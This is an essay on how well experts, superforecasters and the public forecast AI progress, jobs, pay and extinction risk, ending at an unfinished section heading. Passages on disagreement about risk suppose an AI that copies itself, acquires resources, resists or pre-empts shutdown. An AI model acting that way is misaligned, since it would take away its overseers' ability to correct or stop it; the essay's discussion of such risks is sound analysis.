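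The job market for young people has become harder. Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford. LEAP's experts don't expect entry-level hiring in technology to recover quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected people with no more than a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies until 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023.

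These results support both the public and Pew's experts on software engineers, since about half or more of each group expected fewer such jobs. It is too early to judge their forecasts for factory workers. At least six in ten of each group expected AI to reduce factory jobs over 20 years. Building data centres has so far helped to increase those jobs, but that could change well before 2044. The disagreement over truck drivers is also unresolved. The experts probably understand driverless technology better, but there is not yet evidence from employment figures that they are right.

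The evidence on young workers also gives the public some reason to worry more than experts do about job loss. A graduate who can't find a first job has not been dismissed and may not appear in any count of lost jobs. Pew's experts, many of whom already had established careers in AI, had less to fear from a fall in junior hiring.

### Pay and inequality

There is little sign so far that AI has lowered pay in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted mainly through hiring rather than base pay. But some freelancers have lost income. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the monthly earnings of writers on one online platform fell by 5.2% after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

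American workers did become poorer in 2026. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that hourly pay in November was 3% higher than a year earlier, but inflation was near 4%, so pay bought about 1% less (1.03 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 0.99). Neither figure shows that AI was the cause, though many people may blame it.

For the longer run, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected workers to receive a smaller share of a larger economy. They forecast that labour's share of output would fall from about 55% in 2025 to 50% in 2050, or to 45% if AI progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues also worked out how large the economy would be in 2050 if it grew as the economists expected. Multiplying the two gives a rough total for what workers would earn:

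- economists' overall forecast: 0.50 × $43.7 trillion = $21.9 trillion
- rapid AI progress: 0.45 × $54.7 trillion = $24.6 trillion

Workers as a group would thus earn about an eighth more with rapid AI progress, though some could earn much less. The AI experts were more pessimistic and expected labour's share to fall to 40% in the rapid scenario. As with total jobs, the evidence on pay does not yet favour either the public or the experts.

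The public and experts hardly disagree about inequality. The richest 10% of households held 71.2% of US wealth in 2023, and the public, economists and AI experts all gave a median forecast of 75% for 2050, or 80% with rapid AI progress. Only the superforecasters expected rapid AI progress to make almost no difference. It is too early to say which groups are right.

The economists also expected the typical household's yearly income, after inflation, to rise from about $80,600 in 2023 to about $93,200 in 2050. If both forecasts are right, most households will have more to spend while the richest tenth owns a larger share of the country's wealth.

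## Whose AI forecasts have come true

We can already check some forecasts of what AI would be able to do, unlike forecasts of employment in 2050. The results directly test the premise that experts are more likely than the public to be close to the right answer.

Experts have done poorly on such tests before. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that specialists forecast their own subjects hardly better than well-read people from other fields did, and worse than simple statistical rules, though they did beat a group of undergraduates.

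### The 2022 tournament

The XPT extended this kind of test to AI. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics forecast and debated in four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and in September the institute published a study of who had been right.

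Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly where the third-worst of 100 participants would be.

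This supports the third premise, but the 38 questions covered much more than AI. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, so the public's trouble with small probabilities may account for part of the gap. The specialists' accuracy was also unimpressive in absolute terms. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend rule.

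The outcomes of the AI questions were among the biggest surprises. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
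| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the specialists gave these results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the specialists despite having the best forecasting records.

The specialists' AI forecasts may have been more accurate because specialists were more optimistic, not because they knew more about AI. People who expect a lot of a technology may be more likely to specialise in it, and AI exceeded everyone's expectations. Specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters on the climate questions, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines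 to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the machines captured 0.01 million.

The scores also barely correlated with participants' estimates of long-run risks. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not hold clearly different views of the dangers by 2100.

### Two prize problems in mathematics

LEAP is more useful for comparing the public with AI experts because it asks both groups the same questions about AI. In August and September 2025, it surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Only one had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by the end of 2027, rising to 20% for 2030 and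 60% for 2040. According to LEAP, the public largely gave the same answers.

AI solved one of the problems less than a year after the survey closed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. The agents took 88 hours to find the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge and Claude had produced 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

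A third solution may follow. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the problem about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. The Nobel laureate David Gross and four colleagues are examining the 1,147-page proposed solution, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026).

The reasons LEAP's respondents gave help explain why most of their probabilities were low. One mathematician thought that current AI could not do "creative mathematical work" at all. Another expert cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within 18 months. Later reports identified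 the problem as Navier-Stokes.

One sceptic dismissed such statements as "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Hassabis did have a vested interest. But AI solved the problem he seems to have had in mind only about two months later than he had suggested, although OpenAI solved it before DeepMind did. Readers who ignored him because of his job missed useful evidence.

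### What counts as a solution

LEAP's official answer may still be "no" for 2027. Murphy and colleagues decided in advance that the answer would be "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

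Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution only after a suitable outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had published the Navier-Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the two years would run until September 2028. In the only case so far, the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award. A delay that long would take the Riemann hypothesis past the 2030 deadline too.

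The Clay institute's president, Martin Bridson, has called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But he told the BBC that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided about the prize, as The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier-Stokes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. LEAP's rule requires a report of a solution rather than a prize, so a plain statement from the Clay institute might be enough. It isn't clear how LEAP's organisers will interpret the rule.

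At least one forecaster expected this. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and LEAP author, explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030, when the rule mattered less. A mathematician who thought AI couldn't do the work might also have said 2% for 2027. If the official answer is "no", both will get an excellent score, even though only Mayland had the right reason.

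For 2030, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of about 20%, and a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more. The Brier scores, where lower is better, will be:

- if the answer is yes: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for a forecast of 20%, and (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 for a forecast of 50%
- if the answer is no: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 for a forecast of 20%, and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 for a forecast of 50%

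Over many questions like this one, forecasts of 20% would have a lower average squared error than forecasts of 50% only if fewer than 35% of the events happened. At exactly 35%, both would have an average squared error of 0.25, because 0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.04 = 0.25.

Whichever way LEAP settles the question, the public and the experts will get much the same scores, because they gave much the same probabilities. This was one of the most impressive advances in the history of AI, and knowing about AI did not help the typical expert to foresee it. Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public with poor forecasting records tended to expect faster progress on this question, so if the answer is "yes", they may score better on it than those with good records.

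### Scores on FrontierMath

The public and the experts did disagree about FrontierMath. In mid-2025, LEAP asked them to forecast the highest score any AI model would reach by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The table's ranges run from each group's median low estimate to its median high estimate, so a typical respondent thought the score was about as likely to fall inside the range as outside it.

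| By the end of | Experts | Public | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% (23–41%) | 27% (20–35%) | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% (38–70%) | 38% (28–50%) | 87% |
| 2030 | 75% (52–93%) | 50% (36–65%) | 87% |

A simple way to score such forecasts is to measure how far the median is from the result. Like the Brier score, this rewards honesty, because forecasters cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than their true median.

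Only the forecast in the first row has reached its deadline. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so the median expert was 9.7 points too low and the median member of the public was 13.7 points too low. The result was just inside the experts' range and outside the public's. The experts were closer by only four points, on a forecast made about half a year ahead.

The 87% in the other rows is Claude Fable 5's score from 2026. It is already far above both groups' forecasts for 2027. It is also 12 points above the experts' median forecast for 2030 and 37 points above the public's, and the best score can't fall before then.

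However, 87% is a score on the corrected version of the benchmark. Murphy and colleagues had promised to try to have models tested on the original April 2025 version if the problems changed. Epoch AI's audit corrected errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused the benchmark to reject a right answer, even a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the original. The public's forecast of 50% would then be closer than the experts' 75%.

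That is an extreme case, because many of the errors may have been harmless, but the effect is probably large. According to *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), OpenAI reported a score of 51.7% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before the correction. The Decoder reports that the same model scored about 75% on a separate set of harder problems in the corrected version. If the original version proves unusable, LEAP will ask at least three outside specialists to settle the question.

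Respondents were trying to forecast how good AI would become at mathematics, and the experts came closer. The official scores could still come out differently, but no one should get credit for foresight because an answer key was faulty.

### Software tasks and hard programming problems

The gap on software was narrower. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median forecasts for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May.

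If the record had stayed at May's 3.1 hours, the public's median forecast of 3.0 hours would have been closer than the experts' 3.4. The experts' median will be closer if the record at the end of December is above 3.2 hours, six minutes more than in May. It very probably will be, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then.

The result also makes the public's median date of 2037 for eight-hour tasks look much too late. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, and METR's figure had just doubled from 1.5 hours within three weeks of the survey's launch. The experts' date of 2030 may also be too late.

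AI passed the forecasts of LEAP's experts fastest on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The test was small, though. GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, each worth almost seven points. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that could solve a fifth of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 about one time in six, so luck may have raised the score. But the question asks for the highest score of any model, so lucky results count, and forecasters should have allowed for them. The institute's summary gives no median for the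 public, so this case shows an expert error but not whether the public would have made a bigger one.

### Forecasts for 2025 that were about right

Not everyone has underestimated AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about what would happen in AI that year. Most had found it through social media or a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. They were also unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

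| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
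| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on the benchmarks. They were almost exactly right on two, too high on one and too low on two. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained it, about what well-calibrated forecasters would achieve.

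The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look somewhat more accurate than they were. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result, while those made afterwards were a little above it. The median forecast of 40% combined both groups.

The enthusiasts also started from a higher figure than LEAP's experts did. The survey quoted o3's score from OpenAI's own test, while LEAP quoted 19%, from tests that Epoch AI had run itself. The enthusiasts expected a rise of about 16 points in a year and LEAP's experts expected 12 points in about half a year, so the enthusiasts did not expect faster progress. They seem to have come closer to the result partly because their starting figure was too high.

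People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, and if anything slightly worse. Both groups forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the results give little reason to prefer either date, although Eli Lifland notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track to match humans by 2030.

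Away from benchmarks, the same people did worse. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned, and more than three times as much public concern about technology as there was. They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier scores are:

- cybersecurity, forecast at 60%: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
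- acting without human control, forecast at 65%: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, forecast at 30%: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove that the forecasters lacked skill. But their success at forecasting benchmarks did not extend to forecasting how a company would rate the dangers of its own models, and forecasting those ratings is still very different from forecasting actual harm.

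### How much the record supports the experts

On FrontierMath, both groups guessed too low, and the public was further off. The same will very probably be true of the software tasks. The public expected less progress than the experts in most of LEAP's forecasts, so on those questions it will be further off than the experts for as long as AI keeps exceeding the experts' expectations. This is evidence that the public underestimates how fast AI is improving at mathematics and programming more than experts do.

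These results amount to fewer separate tests than they may seem to, however, because FrontierMath, the Millennium problems, METR's tasks and LiveCodeBench Pro all depend on the same few companies' models getting better at mathematics and code. If one improvement in how companies train models raised all of these results, then everyone who failed to foresee it made one mistake rather than four.

Checking forecasts before their deadline also makes low ones look worse than high ones. Suppose one person forecast a score of 50% for the end of 2030 and another forecast 99%. As soon as a model passes 50%, we know that the first forecast was too low, but we can't say that the second was too high until the deadline. A list of forecasts already proven wrong will therefore contain only ones that were too low, however many of the others turn out to be too high. FrontierMath at the end of 2025 is the only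 one of these comparisons between the public and the experts to have reached its deadline, and the experts were closer by four points.

The public may be better than experts at forecasting how quickly people adopt AI. LEAP's experts expected driverless vehicles to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the public expected 5% and the superforecasters 2%. Mayland forecast 2.2%, assuming that the share roughly doubles every year. He argues that AI's abilities grow quickly but come into use slowly, because each new city brings its own regulations. If he is right, the public's forecast will be 2.8 percentage points too high and the experts' 4.8. However, AI companies' revenue grew much faster in 2025 than even enthusiasts expected, which is a reason for doubt.

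There is less evidence about who can accurately forecast AI's harms and its effects on society. Whether AI weakens friendships or causes a disaster depends on how people use it, what governments require and how well companies guard against accidents. Somebody could forecast every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about all of these. The XPT participants with the best short-run scores disagreed about the long-run risks, so we can't use their record to decide whose view to adopt. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years see those risks differently.

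## How to weigh disagreement when no outcome can be checked

The XPT's most accurate participants disagreed about the dangers of AI by 2100, and events may never show which of them was right. Human extinction is the extreme case. If AI caused it, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If people are still here in 2100, that will hardly separate the forecasters either. Suppose one of them gave extinction a 3% chance and another gave it 0.38%. They gave survival 97% and 99.62%, so survival would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only:

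0.9962 ÷ 0.97 = 1.03

Someone who had trusted the two equally would then favour the second by about 51 to 49. Anyone who wants to know how worried to be has to decide whom to believe before the outcome is known.

### What four months of argument changed

In the XPT, 3% was the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 and 0.38% was the superforecasters'. The organisers counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute that ran the tournament, gives these medians:

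| Event caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

The two groups' medians differed eightfold, but members of each group disagreed with one another far more than that. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty.

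Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other, even though the organisers had paid participants to persuade each other over four months. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely because they would not soon be proved wrong. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

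The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant doubted that written threads were adequate for such a complicated subject. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies from "mostly anonymous usernames". A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

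Because nobody could be paid for accuracy about 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the five in the top fifth gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. The lower forecasts may be better, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Their success may therefore reflect familiarity with one another's views rather than skill at predicting AI.

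### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of the tournament's participants had hardly met the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). It looked for the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism movement.

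The two sides argued for eight weeks, online and in one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Both sides forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, a broader category than extinction, which the XPT had used. It also included a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

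| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even the least worried member of the concerned group ended with a higher forecast than the most worried sceptic. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress. The groups could explain each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The study provides little evidence of how common either view is, since Rosenberg and colleagues chose these 22 people because they disagreed.

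The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and a "no" would reassure the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer should be expected to narrow the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant:

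22.7 points − 21.5 points = 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap

So most of the disagreement would remain even if both sides knew the answer. They already agreed on much of what AI would be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they expected very different consequences. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

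The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very unhappy. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Neither starting point is silly, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show which one fits AI.

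### Five tests for choosing between experts

When two specialists contradict each other, a member of the public who listens to both may know too little to judge the subject directly. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) analysed this problem in *Experts* and listed five kinds of evidence that could still help: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

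Listeners can't check most of an expert's premises, which Goldman calls esoteric, but they can see how well each expert answers objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, though they may just be the better debater. In the XPT, sceptics argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. The other side answered that an AI might use a bioweapon, or strike first to prevent people from switching it off. Anyone can follow this exchange, but it takes technical knowledge to judge whether training would produce a machine that resists being switched off. Neither side ran out of replies in the tournament or the later study, so this test doesn't clearly show which side knows more.

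Counting experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. If a second expert is equally reliable and judges independently, the two are 3 × 3 = 9 times as likely to both believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. But if the second always copies the first, the factor stays at 3. Goldman proves that the second expert's agreement also adds no evidence if they copy only some of the time, as long as they are no more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when that expert is wrong.

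Most real cases fall between copying and independence. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For a thousand experts whose errors correlate at 0.1:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 9.9

If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred experts are as informative as 9.2 independent ones, and another nine hundred add the equivalent of less than one. Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of extinction, but AI researchers read the same papers, so 0.1 doesn't seem high. Public opinion should be discounted in the same way, because many people get their ideas about AI from the same news and films.

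*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) nonetheless appeals to the number of people who are worried when it describes a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat. It cites the hundreds of prominent people who signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These figures are good evidence that the worry is respectable. They don't help much in choosing between estimates of 3% and 0.38%, because a superforecaster who gave the lower estimate could have signed the statement too.

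One could also count the public as a second group of judges. Suppose that a majority of experts and a majority of the public disagree on a yes-or-no question. Let e be the chance that the expert majority is right and p the chance that the public majority is, and suppose that they make mistakes independently. With e = 0.8 and p = 0.6:

- the experts are right and the public is wrong: e(1 − p) = 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
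- the public is right and the experts are wrong: p(1 − e) = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

Given that they disagree, the chance that the experts are right is:

e(1 − p) ÷ [e(1 − p) + p(1 − e)] = 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 0.73

The public's dissent should lower confidence in these experts from 80% to 73%. If the public were right only half the time (p = 0.5), its dissent would not change that confidence.

The calculation also assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to begin with, which is a poor assumption for extinction. Suppose instead that something had a 1% chance before anyone gave an opinion, and that each group is as accurate when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no". If the experts then say "yes" and the public says "no", the odds increase by a factor of about 2.7, which raises the probability from 1% to only 2.6%. In any case, the experts and superforecasters in the XPT disagreed about how unlikely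 extinction is. The median expert gave it a 3% chance, so most experts would have answered "no" if forced to choose, as would most superforecasters.

Credentials show whom other experts respect. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, while LeCun has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. The award shows that both understand machine learning extremely well, but not that they know how societies respond to danger, or even that they know AI safety research. The least worried experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with that research.

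Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs as evidence that interests matter. Researchers reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. For AI, it is harder to say in which direction financial interests bias people's views. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10% to 25% chance that things will go catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Few companies say this about their own product, which makes it more believable, though it also advertises how powerful the product is. Safety researchers would have less work if the danger were small. Superforecasters have no obvious financial stake, but they have a reputation for calm judgement to protect.

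In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a listener should do when every expert may be biased, and suggests that this is our usual situation. Goldman thinks that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect. People who see no great danger from AI seldom choose a career in preventing it, so a survey of people in that career will find high estimates of the danger even if every respondent is honest.

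Goldman considers track records perhaps the best test of expertise. An ordinary person can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Astronomers earn trust by making predictions that everyone can later check. Nobody has such a record on extinction. Short-run accuracy doesn't help either, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between it and views of long-run risk. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting some political questions 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation, but were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. The XPT's extinction forecasts covered a much longer period of 78 years.

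The five tests therefore don't show which side is right. They do give reason to put less weight on some opinions, such as the thousandth signature on a statement or the confidence of a person whose funding depends on the answer. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues more generally that assessing the experts, as Goldman recommends, won't reliably give a layperson a better justified view. That seems too pessimistic for eclipse predictions and car repairs, where the layperson can see the results, but about right for predictions of extinction.

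### When equally good judges disagree

Experts have a related problem, because each knows that other able people disagree. Kelly (2006) uses the term "epistemic peers" for people who have the same intellectual virtues, such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and have seen the same evidence and arguments.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal-weight view, that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. For example, two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race from the finishing line, and one sees horse A win while the other sees horse B win. Neither has any reason to trust their own eyes over the other's, so both should become unsure which horse won.

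Elga argues that always favouring your own opinion when a peer disagrees leads to an absurd result. After a dozen disagreements, you could conclude that your peer had been wrong most of the time, and that you were the better judge, without checking a single answer. David Christensen, who also defends moving towards a peer's opinion, adds that a reason for discounting somebody's opinion must not depend on the reasoning in dispute. Under this rule, a sceptic may not dismiss a worried colleague's judgement on the grounds that extinction is obviously far-fetched.

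Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, replies that the evidence itself still counts. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of an event. One person weighs it correctly and says 10%, while a peer misreads it and says 70%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 40%, and are equally reasonable once they do. Kelly finds this unacceptable because averaging a mistaken estimate with a better one would be enough to make the result rational. On Kelly's "total evidence view", the right response depends on the original evidence as well as on how other people judge it, so the first person may have to move less.

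Kelly seems right about what the evidence supports, but this is little practical help to either side of the extinction debate, because whoever has misread the evidence also believes they have read it correctly. An outsider who can't assess the evidence has mostly the experts' opinions to go on, and will end up giving those opinions close to equal weight by default.

Philosophers disagree about the equal-weight view, so its supporters would have to compromise on the view itself. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a view requiring people to compromise on everything can produce incoherent advice. He recommends compromising on many matters, but not on the correct response to disagreement.

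There is also more than one way to split a difference. Take the XPT experts' 3% and the concerned group's 20%, and suppose that both describe the same event and deserve the same weight. The ordinary average is 11.5%. Many forecasters instead average the log-odds, which comes to the same thing as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

- 3% is odds of 3 ÷ 97 = 0.031
- 20% is odds of 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25
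- the combined odds are √(0.031 × 0.25) = 0.088
- as a probability, 0.088 ÷ 1.088 = 8%

The first assumption isn't quite true, since the 20% covers an unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups did forecast the same event, and the choice of averaging method matters even more for them. The ordinary average of their forecasts, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, while the log-odds average is 1.7%.

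The ordinary average makes sense if you think one camp is right but have no idea which. Averaging the log-odds makes more sense if you think both camps are partly right, and it gives much more weight to how confident the sceptics are. Nobody has results showing which method works better for extinction, so giving both sides equal weight could produce an estimate of one in ten or one in sixty.

### Whether the public and experts are peers

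On Kelly's definition, the public and AI experts are not peers on the whole question, because most people haven't seen the evidence. The XPT's experts and superforecasters are much closer to being peers. They had months to read each other's arguments, and their short-run forecasts were about equally accurate. But they differ in how much they trust a long chain of theoretical reasoning, and each side could say that the other is worse at judging this kind of subject. Elga expects this in most complicated disputes, where people disagree about so many connected matters that they don't regard each other as peers.

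The public is closer to being the experts' equal on some parts of the question. To estimate the chance of extinction, forecasters need a view on whether governments would regulate AI effectively, whether firms would give it control of critical systems to save money, and whether people would act on early warnings. Teams in the XPT argued about the first two at length. A researcher who trains models has no special training in any of these subjects. Many members of the public who work as civil servants, power company engineers or local politicians probably know more about them. A typical member of the public may know only as much as the researcher, but that still makes the two peers on these points.

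The public's estimate of extinction risk depends too heavily on how the question is asked to be a useful third opinion. A survey would be more informative if it asked people only about the parts of the problem they know something about, such as how their own workplace would respond to a warning.

### For and against deferring anyway

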